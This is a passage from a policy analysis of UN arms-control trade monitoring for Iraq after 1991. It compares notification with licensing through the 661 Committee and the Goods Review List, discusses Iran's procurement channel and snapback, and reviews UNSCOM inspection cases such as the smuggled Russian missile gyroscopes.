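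A 70 per cent mismatch rate is therefore probably too pessimistic for a system like Iraq's, but it shows that a mismatch alone is poor evidence of cheating. If five of the 567 discrepancies had concealed an illegal sale, an investigator who picked one discrepancy at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding a culprit. The OPCW asks governments to explain their discrepancies, but some check their records and find no error. A joint unit needs enough staff to resolve the mundane cases quickly, so that they don't delay work on the serious ones.

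### Why comparison cannot find a shipment that nobody reports

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many items are missing from both of two lists. Suppose Iraq reports 90 shipments, supplier governments report 80, and 72 appear on both lists. Iraq has reported 72 of the governments' 80 shipments, or 90 per cent. If Iraq has also reported 90 per cent of all shipments, the true total is 100. The two lists together contain 98 different shipments, so two are missing from both.

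The comparison works only if a shipment missing from one list is no more likely than other shipments to be missing from the second. Smuggling breaks that condition, because a buyer who wants to hide a purchase looks for a supplier who will hide it too. Iraq could have reported every innocent purchase and smuggled in fifty other shipments, and the two lists would still have agreed.

The two reports were also less independent than they might seem, because the mechanism relied on Iraq to explain the process to its suppliers and give them the number. A small company that had never sold to Iraq might first hear of its duty to report from its Iraqi customer, and a customer buying in secret would not mention it. The number made honest reports easier to match, but the joint unit still needed governments to tell their own exporters about the rules.

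### Goods that changed destination on the way

Transshipment, which Iraq had used before 1990, left a gap in the reports. Customs officers usually treat goods in transit as never having been imported, so a transit country had no import to report. The mechanism's designers partly closed this gap by requiring a transit country to notify the joint unit if it learned that goods had been redirected to Iraq after leaving their country of origin. A similar rule covered bonded warehouses, where traders can store goods without paying import duty until they decide where to send them. A government had to notify the unit if it learned that listed goods in such a warehouse were now bound for Iraq.

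Suppose the manufacturer had sold the fermenter to a trading company that claimed to be buying it for a dairy in another country. The manufacturer's government would send no form, since nobody had mentioned Iraq. If the trading company later changed the shipping papers to name the institute near Baghdad, and customs officers in the transit country learned of it, their government would have to report the shipment. But if the company didn't change the papers and a driver took the crate over the Iraqi border, the transit country's government wouldn't know the crate had gone to Iraq and would have broken no rule.

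The mechanism's definition of a supplier had the same limit, because it covered only those involved in a transaction who became aware that a listed item would end up in Iraq. This was broad enough to include brokers and freight companies, but it also gave them a reason not to ask where the goods were going. Resolution 1051 also required governments to report attempts to get round the system, but they could report only what they knew.

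A duty to find out the final destination would have been stronger, but it would have forced busy ports to investigate a great deal of cargo unrelated to Iraq, and the designers wanted to avoid unduly burdening governments. Their choice was reasonable because UN inspectors could also look for the goods in Iraq, where they had the right to inspect any point of entry without notice and to make Iraq hold a consignment unopened until they could examine it.

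### The penalty for not reporting

If inspectors found an item in Iraq whose import should have been reported but was not, they could treat the missing report as a breach of the monitoring rules. The mechanism created a "strong presumption" that Iraq had bought the item for prohibited purposes. UNSCOM or the IAEA could then dispose of it under the provisions of Resolution 687 that applied to Iraq's weapons.

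Without this presumption, Iraq would have had little reason to report anything. Inspectors would tag a reported fermenter and visit it regularly. If the only penalty for hiding one had been the same tag later, Iraq would have risked nothing by hiding it. Under the presumption, Iraq could lose a fermenter it had hidden, and inspectors did not have to prove that anyone planned to grow anthrax in it.

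Applied strictly, though, the rule would have been unfair. The OPCW's figures show that governments often get their reports wrong with no apparent wish to deceive, and an inspector following the rule to the letter could have destroyed a hospital's equipment because a clerk had lost a form. A presumption can at least be rebutted with evidence. If the supplier's government had reported the fermenter, and the institute could produce an ordinary contract and was visibly making vaccine, a missing Iraqi form would look like carelessness. It would not look like carelessness if the papers named a dairy in another country. Iraq's duty to keep records could therefore help it, since the files inspectors used to check a purchase could also clear an honest buyer.

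### When reported imports were too large

Iraq could also report every purchase correctly and still buy more than it needed. The growth media it imported in 1988 would have lasted its hospitals almost 200 years. If Iraq had split such an order among ten countries, none of their governments would have seen the total, but the joint unit could add up the reports. The unit could also notice goods of a higher quality than any permitted Iraqi programme required. Iraq had to report its exports of listed items too, so it could not explain a surplus just by claiming to have resold the goods.

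If UNSCOM or the IAEA concluded that imports of an item were excessive, the joint unit would first inform Iraq and call on it to stop arranging to buy more. It would then send all states a circular recommending that they make no new commitments to supply the item until further notice. The recommendation did not cover contracts that companies had already signed. For those, UNSCOM or the IAEA could consult the supplier governments in confidence about what to do, though the goods might already be on their way.

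## Recording a sale or requiring permission for it

The joint unit could advise governments to stop selling an item to Iraq, but it could not forbid a sale. Under a licensing system, such as the US one for AI chip exports, the exporter cannot ship the goods until an official approves the sale. The Security Council chose not to create a licensing system in 1996, but while the embargo lasted, most notified goods also needed the 661 Committee's approval.

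### Why the Council chose notification

The UN Security Council's *3644th Meeting* (1996) records a 35-minute debate on the mechanism on 27 March 1996. Tono Eitel, the German ambassador who chaired the 661 Committee, told members that the mechanism was for passing on information, not an international licensing regime. It would let inspectors monitor work relevant to banned weapons without impeding Iraq's right to trade for other purposes. Egypt and Indonesia insisted on the same right, because Iraq needed imports for its economic and social development. Egypt was also uneasy that the mechanism had no end date, which it called unprecedented for the Council. A permanent UN power to refuse purchases would have been much harder to accept than a permanent duty to report them.

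Russia's concerns were closer to those of an exporter. Its delegate welcomed changes to the draft that had limited the mechanism to notification, and said the mechanism set no precedent. Russia wanted guarantees that trade secrets would be protected. It also feared double standards if UNSCOM told one country that Iraq already had enough of an item while other countries went on selling it. In that case, it suggested, UNSCOM should show that country what the others had supplied.

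Nobody in the debate argued for licensing. The United States and Britain were the members most likely to want it, but they could already block individual sales in the 661 Committee, so they gave up little by accepting notification while the embargo lasted. All fifteen members voted for the resolution.

### Two procedures for one shipment

If the veterinary institute near Baghdad wanted to pay for its fermenter with oil money, the purchase required other paperwork besides the notification forms. The Independent Inquiry Committee, chaired by the former US central banker Paul Volcker, describes that paperwork in *Management of the Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005).

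Iraq first had to list the fermenter in the distribution plan it proposed for each phase of about six months, and the UN Secretary-General had to approve the plan. The manufacturer then signed a contract with an Iraqi ministry and sent it to the UN through its own country's diplomatic mission. From October 1997 the contract went to the Office of the Iraq Programme, where customs experts checked the price and paperwork before passing the contract to the 661 Committee. The Committee also learned through the mechanism when a contract included goods on the 1051 list.

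If the Committee approved, the manufacturer could ship the fermenter to one of four entry points. The bank paid the manufacturer from the UN account only after employees of a private inspection company certified the fermenter's arrival there. Their job was only to confirm that the goods in the contract had arrived. UNSCOM's weapons inspectors were responsible for following the fermenter to the institute.

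### How one member could stop a contract

The 661 Committee decided in August 1990 to act only by consensus, which gave every member a veto. This was stricter than the Council's own rule, which requires nine votes out of fifteen and gives a veto only to the five permanent members.

The Committee used a "no objection" procedure for oil-for-food contracts. Members had two days to object to food and medicine and seven days to object to other goods. A contract counted as approved if nobody objected. But any member could place a contract on hold while it asked for more information or considered the answer, and the chairman could not overrule a hold. One former chairman told Volcker's investigators that the job was "most miserable" because the permanent members dominated the Committee and were so divided.

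Reuters' *Washington Blocks* reported in February 2002 that the United States had placed nearly all the holds on contracts. According to UN News' *Iraq*, members often gave missing technical specifications or a potential dual use as their reason. One week's new holds included diesel locomotives, and the total rose sharply that week, largely because of a single electricity contract worth $147 million.

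Holds reached their highest recorded value in late June 2002. The UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003) counted 2,202 applications on hold at that point, worth over $5.4 billion. In March, holds stood at $5.27 billion, and the UN had approved contracts worth about $32.5 billion since the programme began, so about a seventh of the combined value of approved and held contracts was on hold.

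### The humanitarian complaint and the security reply

UN officials complained that the holds were keeping essential goods from Iraqi civilians. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme for Six Months* (2001) summarises a report in which the Secretary-General called the level of holds unacceptably high. Benon Sevan, who ran the Office of the Iraq Programme, expressed "grave concern" to the Committee about the surge in holds, in a letter quoted by CASI, a British group that campaigned against the sanctions. Sevan was a compromised witness, because Volcker's investigators later found that he had secretly obtained allocations of Iraqi oil for a trading company and made nearly $150,000 from them.

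Figures in the United Nations' *Weekly Update* (2002) for early March also support the complaint, because they separate the holds by who was responsible for the wait. In 252 cases, worth $499 million, the supplier had failed to answer the Committee's questions for more than 60 days. In another 658 cases, worth almost $2 billion, missing paperwork could not excuse the delay, because the supplier had answered more than 60 days earlier and the member responsible for the hold had still not decided.

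Lifting every hold would not have brought all the goods to Iraq at once, because other things also slowed the programme. The Secretary-General blamed Iraq for contracting slowly and for submitting its distribution plan late, then amending it thousands of times. Money was also short because oil prices had dropped and Iraq was exporting less. In March 2002, 744 approved contracts worth $1.73 billion lacked funds.

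The reply on security grounds was that Iraq would misuse some of these goods. In *UNSC Adopts a New Export Control System on Iraq*, US Secretary of State Colin Powell (2002) argued that "firm, focused controls" had to stay to prevent Iraq from rebuilding its weapons. Volcker's investigators later found evidence for part of this. Senior Iraqi officials often told civilian ministries to buy goods for the defence ministry, the intelligence service and the weapons industry, none of which could legitimately use the programme. The Ministry of Agriculture bought many of these goods, and the most common were vehicles, especially trucks. After December 1998 there were no weapons inspectors in Iraq to check where a pump or a truck had gone, so refusing the sale was the main protection left.

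Iraq chose its own suppliers and favoured companies from countries it thought sympathetic to ending the sanctions. Russian companies sold it $3.8 billion of goods under the programme and French companies $3.0 billion, while American and British companies together sold $406.5 million. The United States could therefore block contracts at little cost to its own exporters, while Russia and France had commercial reasons to want them approved. Requiring permission for sales gives a buyer a strong motive to reward the governments that grant it.

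### The Goods Review List

The Council first reduced the Committee's role in December 1999, when Resolution 1284 let the Office of the Iraq Programme approve certain civilian goods on "green lists" without sending the contracts to the Committee. The Committee still had to consider most contracts.

Resolution 1409 of 14 May 2002 went much further by requiring the Committee's approval only for contracts that contained something on the Goods Review List. Until then, every contract had needed approval unless its goods were on a green list. *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List*, a US government text, gives the new list's length as 300 pages. The new list covered everything on the 1051 list, as well as equipment with uses in conventional warfare, such as night vision systems, advanced telecommunications equipment and heavy trailers.

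The Council revised the procedure that December. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1454 (2002)* (2002) set these time limits:

| Step | Who acts | Working days | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the paperwork and register the application | Office of the Iraq Programme | 10 | No rule |
| Look for listed goods | UNMOVIC and the IAEA | 10 | The application counts as approved |
| Ask for a second look at a finding of listed goods | Exporting government or UN agency | 10 | The listed goods go to the Committee |
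| Decide on listed goods | 661 Committee | 10 | The goods count as approved |
| Consider an answer to the Committee's questions | 661 Committee | 20 | The goods count as approved |

A contract without listed goods could therefore pass in four weeks, and one with listed goods in eight, if nobody asked a question. When a contract included both listed and unlisted goods, the exporter could ship the unlisted ones while the Committee considered the rest. The Committee still made decisions the same way, so one member could presumably still block a listed item.

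The December revision also dealt with two problems UNSCOM had met with the 1051 list. Sprayers now needed review only if they could produce droplets averaging 15 microns or less, as well as exceeding the old flow rate. For powdered growth media, several antibiotics and some pesticides, the Office of the Iraq Programme was to work out how much Iraqi civilians normally used. It could approve purchases up to that amount itself, but larger ones went to the Committee. Buying in small packages would not get around this limit. Russia and Syria abstained on this revision, according to UN News' *Security Council adjusts reviewable list of goods under Iraq oil-for-food programme* (2002), whereas the vote on Resolution 1409 had been unanimous.

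### What changed in 2002

Between 1 July 2002, when the new system started, and the end of the year, the Office of the Iraq Programme fully processed 4,563 applications worth about $8.6 billion. UNMOVIC and the IAEA found listed goods in only 193 of them. Most of these goods were heavy vehicles, but they also included veterinary vaccines, corrosion-resistant pumps and respirators. By the end of the year, the Committee had finished with 74 of the 193 applications and turned down 53 of those. It was now refusing most of the applications it reviewed, which suggests that the list was picking out the right contracts, or at least the ones the Committee's members disagreed about.

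A review of the old holds tested the complaint against them. The Office of the Iraq Programme returned the held contracts that contained goods on the 1051 list, and their exporters could apply again. UNMOVIC and the IAEA re-examined the others, 1,860 applications worth almost $4.7 billion. They found nothing on the Goods Review List in 969 of them, or 52 per cent, and the Office approved these. The approved goods included medicines, laboratory supplies, water-treatment equipment and generators. This does not prove that all of those holds were unreasonable, since a member might have had doubts about a buyer rather than a product, but the United States had agreed to the list and these contracts contained nothing on it.

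Some of the backlog remained after the holds ended. UNMOVIC and the IAEA still had questions about another 753 old contracts, worth almost $2.6 billion, so their suppliers were now waiting for technical experts rather than a committee of diplomats.

### The procurement channel for Iran

The Council set up a different permission system for Iran in 2015, when Resolution 2231 endorsed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran's agreement with six major powers to limit its nuclear programme. If a company wanted to sell Iran certain nuclear or nuclear-related dual-use goods, its government had to get approval for each sale through a "procurement channel".

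*Information on the Procurement Channel*, a guide from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the steps. The exporting government sent a proposal to the Security Council, which forwarded it to a Procurement Working Group made up of the countries in the deal, including Iran. The group, coordinated by an EU official, had a fixed time to review the proposal and recommend approval or disapproval. The Council then made the final decision and told the exporting government. Iran therefore helped to review its own imports, a role Iraq never had.

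Like the controls on Iraq, the channel combined notification with permission, because some activities the deal allowed needed only a notification to the Council.

Few governments used it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* counted 16 proposals by mid-June 2017, only six from the first year. Two others concerned goods going to Iran temporarily for an exhibition. A United Nations (2017) presentation that July put the total at 18, with 12 approved, 3 pending and 3 withdrawn. No proposal had been refused, though governments may have withdrawn some to avoid a refusal. A later UN Security Council (2018) report covers 13 proposals from three countries. The group recommended approving eight, governments withdrew two, and three were still under review.

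The United States left the deal in May 2018, and the proposals later stopped. The United Nations (2022) recorded eight notifications but no new proposals in the second half of 2022. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025) shows that the group held its 95th to 99th meetings between December 2024 and May 2025 with no proposals to review. Fear of American sanctions probably deterred many exporters. The lack of proposals does not show whether Iran had stopped buying such goods or was getting them some other way.

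On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of significantly breaking the deal and started a procedure known as snapback. Under Resolution 2231, the earlier UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. On 19 September a draft resolution to do that received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (Mishra, 2025). A second attempt also failed, and the thirty days ran out on 27 September.

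Governments still disagree about whether the snapback was valid. The UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) sets out both positions. Britain, France and Germany hold that six sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2010 are back in force. China, Russia and Iran hold that the snapback was invalid and that all of Resolution 2231's provisions ended on 18 October 2025. Britain argued at a Council meeting in 2026 that Resolution 2231 also remained in force, according to a UN transcript.

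In the European view, the old sanctions now govern sales to Iran, while China and Russia hold that the resolution that set up the procurement channel has expired. The mandate of the diplomat who ran the Council's side of the work also ended on 18 October. So an exporter should treat the channel as defunct whichever side is right, although the Secretary-General's report does not expressly declare it closed.

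### Delay, workload, evidence and evasion

Silence had always counted as consent in the 661 Committee. Contracts got stuck because a member could place a hold and then take as long as it liked to consider the supplier's answer. The rules of December 2002 set a deadline for that step too, and any licensing system that lets officials ask questions needs one. With notification, the sale can go ahead while officials ask questions, but a dangerous item may arrive before they have an answer.

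Notification is also less work for the office that runs it. The joint unit learned of about 60 actual or potential transactions in six months of 1998, while the Office of the Iraq Programme processed 4,563 applications in the second half of 2002. Much of that gap arose because trade had grown and the Office handled every kind of civilian good, but licensing also added work. Under notification, exporters and their governments decide whether a product is on the list. Under the Goods Review List, UN officials and experts had to search thousands of applications to find the 193 that mattered, though this meant they could catch an exporter who had misread the list.

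Requiring permission for a sale produces better paperwork than just recording it, because an applicant who leaves a question unanswered loses the sale. Under the oil-for-food programme, suppliers had to provide the contract and full technical specifications, and they were not paid until the goods arrived. However, the application gave only the exporter's side of the sale, while the Resolution 1051 mechanism required a separate report from Iraq.

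Approval did not stop Iraq from diverting trucks after delivery. By contrast, UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq tried to use any of its declared imports for banned weapons between 1996 and 1998. The system in place then could not block imports, but inspectors could check on them in person.

A buyer who wants to hide a purchase will avoid both systems, and Iraq did smuggle goods outside the oil-for-food programme. But requiring permission can also push honest buyers into smuggling. A hospital that has waited six months for approval to buy a generator may turn to a smuggler, and inspectors who find the generator then have to work out whether it was smuggled for a weapons programme or for ordinary use. Reporting a purchase is very little trouble for an honest buyer, so failing to report one is more suspicious than buying without permission.

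For most dual-use goods, notification is therefore the better choice as long as inspectors can follow the goods. Requiring permission makes more sense for items that inspectors could easily lose track of, such as trucks, and for countries that inspectors cannot enter. Inspectors could not enter Iraq from December 1998 to November 2002, and for most of that time the Committee was holding up water-treatment equipment as well as trucks.

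## Inspecting imports and finding unreported ones

After a notification reached New York, UNSCOM's inspectors in Iraq had to check whether the goods arrived, where they went and whether they stayed there. A small import group at the Baghdad Monitoring and Verification Centre did the first part, and separate groups for chemical, biological and missile equipment did most of the rest.

### Following a shipment inside Iraq

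Suppose the veterinary institute's fermenter reaches the Iraqi border on 1 June 1997, as planned. UNSCOM explained in October 1998 that the import group's main aim was to verify the arrival of goods like this one. Its inspectors can examine the fermenter at the point of entry or wait until it is at the institute. In both places they can compare it with the two forms, and they would easily notice a 500-litre vessel declared as 300 litres. According to UNSCOM (1997), the group often worked with experts from the other groups, so a biologist could confirm that the machine matched its description in the forms.

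An inspector then tags the fermenter so colleagues can recognise it later, and adds it to the institute's inventory. UNSCOM (1995) planned to account for every item in its inventories until Iraq used it up, disposed of it or could no longer operate it. A well-built steel vessel could stay on the inventory for decades. The biological group makes the later visits, some without notice. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997) gives an average of four inspections a year for each monitored site.

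Iraq's half-yearly declaration is due on 15 July, six weeks after the fermenter arrives, and it has to include the institute's equipment. UNSCOM can then compare the declaration with the notifications and its own inventory. If the fermenter is missing only from the declaration, Iraq has reported buying it but has not declared where it is in use. If the declaration includes a fermenter that appears in no notification, either Iraq bought it before the mechanism began or someone failed to report the import.

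The declarations were the least reliable of the three records. Iraq's biological declaration of July 1997 used an old format, although UNSCOM had supplied a new one in December 1995 at Iraq's request. It also repeated earlier errors and left out equipment. UNSCOM often found that a site had given accurate information to Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, which had then altered it before passing it on. Inspectors could discover this only by asking the site directly, and Iraq made that harder by ordering its sites to refuse entry unless someone from the Directorate was present.

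Tags also had a limit. They identified equipment but did not keep it in place, and Iraq sometimes moved tagged equipment without telling UNSCOM. In late October 1997 Iraq announced that it would no longer accept American inspectors, and monitoring inspections stopped until 22 November. During the break Iraq removed monitored items from their sites. When UNSCOM asked about them, Iraq replied that it was not necessary to provide the information. After several visits to investigate, UNSCOM reported that it had found no direct evidence of prohibited use, but this was less reassuring than a visit or camera recording from those weeks would have been.

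### Why a few dozen shipments were too many

The joint unit received few notifications. It had learned of about 75 transactions by October 1997, a year after supplier governments began reporting, and learned of about 50 more in the six months to April 1998 and about 60 in the six months to October 1998. That makes about 185 in two years, or fewer than two a week, and some were planned sales that may never have gone ahead.

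Each transaction could require several inspections. The import group made some 130 inspections in the six months to October 1997, including visits to points of entry. Pearson had counted about 30 transactions by April of that year, so roughly 45 of the 75 were new, and the group made nearly three inspections for each new one. A year later the group had five inspectors. They made some 70 inspections between early October and mid-December 1998, although Iraq halted UNSCOM's work for seventeen days of that period.

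UNSCOM nevertheless warned in April 1998 that it would need "significant additional resources" to carry out its existing procedures fully. It did not say how it would divide those resources, but its figures suggest that checking new arrivals was the smaller part of the work. Every machine that inspectors tagged at the border or discovered at a site added to the number they had to visit.

| Tagged equipment | October 1997 | October 1998 |
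|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 323 | 518 |
| Biological | 893 | 1,335 |
| Missile | 143 | 159 |
| Total | 1,359 | 2,012 |

The total rose by 48 per cent in a year when the joint unit learned of only about 110 transactions, so many of the new tags must have gone on equipment already in Iraq. The table also leaves out most of what UNSCOM was monitoring. In 1997 the chemical group had to watch several thousand other pieces of equipment and thousands of tons of chemicals, and the missile group had tagged more than 2,000 permitted missiles to make sure Iraq did not extend their range. In October 1998 the four groups had 32 inspectors in total, plus three laboratory chemists and an explosives specialist.

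Money alone would not have solved the problem, because UNSCOM had trouble finding qualified inspectors for some groups. It also relied heavily on governments to lend it staff, aircraft and equipment. UNSCOM's *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) put its cash costs at $20 million to $25 million a year and estimated that contributions in kind covered two thirds of the total cost. The total was therefore around $60 million to $75 million a year, though this included the search for old weapons as well as the monitoring.

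UNSCOM's concern that it would need more staff in the future was reasonable. If notified trade had grown to five times its 1998 level after sanctions ended, three inspections for each transaction would have meant about 900 inspections every six months. All four monitoring groups together had made just over 700 in the six months to October 1997. An agency has an interest in saying that it needs more staff, but UNSCOM was also considering whether to monitor less.

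Supplier governments mostly cooperated, but some added to the work because they did not understand which items they had to report or how. UNSCOM found that this was still true in April 1998, eighteen months after governments had begun reporting.

### What exposed the unreported goods

UNSCOM and UNMOVIC described four main cases of unreported or undeclared goods that came to light between 1995 and 1998, none of them through a notification. But UNSCOM kept the forms confidential, so it may have caught other purchases that it never made public.

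| Goods | When Iraq obtained them | What exposed them | Known link to banned weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gyroscopes | 1995 | An intelligence tip, followed by Jordan's seizure of a shipment | Parts from long-range missiles |
| Several hundred pieces of dual-use equipment | Mostly unknown | Inspections | Suitable for weapons work, but the finds did not prove such use |
| "Local market" goods | Noticed in 1996–1998 | Inspections | None reported |
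| Growth media admitted in December 1998 | Probably before 1991 | A document | Bought for the biological weapons programme |

### The missile gyroscopes of 1995

The gyroscope case happened before the mechanism began. Wi'am Gharbiya, a Palestinian-Jordanian businessman, bought gyroscopes and accelerometers in Russia for Iraq. These instruments measure a missile's rotation and acceleration so that its guidance system can keep it on course. Orlov and Potter (1998) pieced together Gharbiya's dealings in *The Mystery of the Sunken Gyros* from interviews with Russian, Iraqi, UNSCOM and Western sources, most of whom they did not name.

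By their account, Gharbiya first went to Moscow in September 1993. In August 1994 the director of an Iraqi missile centre agreed to pay him $3.9 million for guidance instruments and other missile parts. The two put this agreement in a secret protocol to a contract for raw materials and electronics. Gharbiya found the instruments at an institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that was dismantling submarine-launched nuclear missiles.

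Each step of the sale attracted little attention. In 1995 the institute sold the instruments to a Russian front company. This did not break export rules because both parties were Russian. Another company handled the customs papers, which described the goods as "micromotors". *800 Russian Gyroscopes to Iraq* (Orlov, 1998) reports that Gharbiya later argued the customs catalogue had no heading for gyroscopes. The price was only $120,000, and Orlov thought a larger sum might have alerted customs or the security service. Royal Jordanian Airlines flew the goods to Amman, where they stayed in a customs warehouse until Gharbiya could supply papers for Baghdad.

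Some of the instruments reached Baghdad by late July 1995. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the organiser of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected on 8 August. A week later the director of the missile centre ordered his staff to dump instruments in the Tigris. On 10 November Jordan seized a shipment of 240 gyroscopes and accelerometers. UNSCOM reported in December that Iraq had denied trying to buy them but then acknowledged that some were in the country. Later that month Iraqi divers, under UNSCOM's direction, pulled more than 200 missile parts out of the Tigris.

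It is unclear who first revealed the operation. Orlov and Potter write that Jordan acted on an intelligence tip but do not name its source. They also say UNSCOM learned of the exports at about the time the instruments went into the Tigris. Orlov thought Kamel had probably talked about the gyroscopes after he defected, which would fit the timing, but Orlov offered no proof. UNSCOM had been monitoring Iraq's missile sites since August 1994, but none of these accounts credits a routine inspection with the discovery.

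The number of instruments is also uncertain. George, a journalist writing from London, dated the seizure to October and counted 115 gyroscopes and accelerometers, while Disarmament Diplomacy, an arms control journal, cited early reports of 115 gyroscopes. In April 1998 Orlov wrote that Gharbiya had bought 800 gyroscopes. His later article with Potter gives about 800 parts of all kinds, including 240 gyroscopes and 240 accelerometers. By those figures, about 180 gyroscopes and accelerometers, enough for some 30 missiles, were still missing after the seizure in Jordan and the search of the river. The later figures are more plausible because they include equal numbers of the two instruments, and the guidance system used three of each. But Orlov and Potter warned that everyone involved had described the goods imprecisely.

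UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (April 1996) cited Iraq's elaborate system for buying missile parts as a reason to start the mechanism soon. But the mechanism would probably not have caught Gharbiya. Iraq could not have reported parts that it was forbidden to own, and the Russian seller had disguised the export. Jordan would have had to notify the joint unit once it learned that goods in its warehouse were bound for Iraq, but it would still have needed the tip to find out.

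Russia's response also showed that a government could promise to report its companies' sales to Iraq and still have little power over a company that hid a sale. Russia's security service opened a criminal case in April 1996, but prosecutors dropped it in February 1998, saying that the institute had sold the instruments as scrap metal. Orlov and Potter argued that prosecutors could have used a smuggling law if they had wanted to. They also found that Russia had no regulation against breaking the embargo on Iraq until November 1997, more than a year after supplier governments had begun sending notifications to New York.

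### Undeclared equipment

In the six months to April 1997, UNSCOM's inspectors visited sites with several hundred pieces of dual-use equipment that Iraq had not declared. The chemical group reported about 200 important pieces, such as heat exchangers, glass reactor vessels and distillation columns, and about 800 related ones. The "several hundred" presumably excludes most of the related pieces.

UNSCOM did not say when Iraq had obtained the hundreds of pieces of equipment that inspectors found. Iraq had probably obtained much of it before the full mechanism began, only six months earlier. In the following six months, chemical inspectors found glass equipment that Iraq had imported for its former chemical weapons programme. The hundreds of pieces are therefore good evidence that Iraq's declarations were incomplete, but they do not show how many imports had escaped the mechanism.

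The discoveries continued until the inspectors left. In the last ten weeks they could work in 1998, chemical inspectors found undeclared storage vessels, alloy sheet, pipes and valves. Biological inspectors found filter presses, safety cabinets, a fermenter control unit and growth media. UNSCOM reported in April 1999 that the chemical group detected no banned activity during its inspections in this period.

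UNSCOM had tagged most of the undeclared chemical items it found before October 1998. Under the mechanism, it could have presumed that any recent import Iraq had failed to report was bought for banned purposes. The tagging suggests that UNSCOM usually thought it was dealing with old equipment or bad record-keeping, though it did not explain each decision.

### Goods from the "local market"

Iraqi factories and laboratories had some foreign goods that Iraq should have reported but that the mechanism had no record of. UNMOVIC says inspectors noticed several such purchases between 1996 and 1998. Iraq said the sites had bought the goods from private Iraqi trading companies, on what it called the "local market".

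This could well have been true, but it did not excuse Iraq. Someone had imported the goods, and Iraq had to report listed imports whoever bought them. The arrangement did make it harder to establish who was responsible. A factory manager could truthfully tell an inspector that the factory had imported nothing, and the trader who had might have no connection with any site that UNSCOM monitored.

UNMOVIC saw the local market as a new way of buying, in which private entrepreneurs and their contacts replaced ministries and state trading companies. Iraq relied on it more after the inspectors left. This weakened a reporting system designed around a government buyer, because officials who filled in the forms might not know what every trader was importing.

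An Iraqi trader who did not report a shipment probably faced little risk of punishment in an Iraqi court. UNSCOM's monitoring plan required Iraq to ban prohibited weapons work by anyone under its jurisdiction and to punish offenders. Iraq repeatedly promised to pass such a law, but in April 1999 UNSCOM reported that it still did not appear to have done so. UNSCOM had also expected Iraq to need new administrative rules, and possibly new laws, to make the import mechanism work.

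Inspectors could look beyond the factories. In October 1996 an UNSCOM team visited trading companies as well as industrial sites to investigate Iraq's missile purchases since 1991. The team filled some gaps in UNSCOM's knowledge but still had concerns, including about an undeclared attempt to get foreign help with a key engine part. A month later another team studied how Iraq imported goods, and in 1998 inspectors examined the customs service. But these investigations were occasional, and five people could not keep track of every trader in the country.

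### Tracing goods back to the seller

When inspectors found an unreported machine, they could often trace it to the company that had sold it. According to UNMOVIC, they read brand names, serial numbers and labels, and checked the shipping marks on crates, which often included a code for the end user. They searched ministries and companies for contracts, and looked in Iraqi banks for codes in account numbers and letters of credit that identified which organisation had paid. They also questioned everyone from senior managers to the truck drivers who had delivered the goods.

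Once inspectors had a supplier's name, they could ask the supplier or its government what else Iraq had bought. Precise information from suppliers led them to dozens of undeclared pieces of equipment from the chemical weapons programme. But in April 1998 UNSCOM complained that some governments, including those of Security Council members, had for years failed to provide information that UNSCOM knew they had.

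Tracing worked best for large items with serial numbers. Iraq had imported 819 long-range missiles by 1988, and a former supplier gave UNSCOM their quantity and serial numbers. By October 1997 UNSCOM could account for 817 of them, including missiles that Iraq had secretly destroyed in 1991. UNSCOM could account for these because laboratories in France, Russia and the United States helped analyse the remains, and inspectors identified engines from 83 of the 85 missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed.

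The same method was much less effective for growth media, which come as powder in drums. Even if inspectors knew how much Iraq had bought, they could not tell from an empty drum whether someone had used the contents to make a vaccine or grow anthrax, or had thrown them away. In July 1998 a team of international experts concluded that it could not verify how much growth media Iraq had bought, used or destroyed.

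### The growth media admitted in December 1998

Packaging helped UNSCOM get the supplier information it used to press Iraq into its 1995 admissions. According to UNMOVIC, inspectors identified one former supplier from the original packaging of material they found in Iraq.

They continued to suspect that Iraq had not reported everything. In March 1997 an international panel concluded that Iraq had failed to declare some imports for its biological weapons programme, particularly growth media. By October UNSCOM had calculated that the unaccounted-for media were enough to make more than three times as much anthrax as Iraq said it had produced. The calculation did not show that the additional anthrax existed.

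Between 6 and 10 December 1998, a team in Baghdad asked Iraq for several documents, including a logbook of imports for the biological weapons programme, but Iraq did not provide them. The team also showed Iraqi officials a document recording an import of growth media that Iraq had never declared. Iraq admitted the import and later revised its figures in an informal paper for members of the Security Council.

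Iraq probably imported the media before 1991, years before there was any mechanism for reporting it. UNSCOM did not give the date of the import, but it described the media as having been for Iraq's biological warfare programme, whose weapons Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991. In December 1998 inspectors established that an earlier declaration was false, but they did not catch a new shipment.

Inspectors made two other discoveries in the same weeks that are easy to confuse with this one. Biological inspectors found undeclared growth media during ordinary monitoring visits, but UNSCOM did not say how old the media were or link them to weapons. Another team investigated an import of yeast extract, an ingredient of growth media, and clarified part of what Iraq had done with it.

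UNSCOM did not say where it got the document, but the team could use it to check Iraq's declaration when Iraq had not produced its own import records.

### Undeclared goods and evidence of weapons work

To prove that there was a weapons programme, inspectors needed not just an undeclared machine but evidence of what somebody had done with it, such as traces of a warfare agent, a modified missile or an order to start production. They also looked for such evidence at declared sites. In December 1998, for example, they checked their tags on 249 Iraqi missiles and found no forbidden modifications.

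UNMOVIC found no sign that Iraq used declared imports for banned weapons in 1996–1998, which is consistent with this record. But Iraq decided which imports to declare, so the finding is little evidence about goods it bought in secret. Even for the declared goods, inspections may have deterred Iraq from misusing them, or Iraq may have bought them for innocent purposes.

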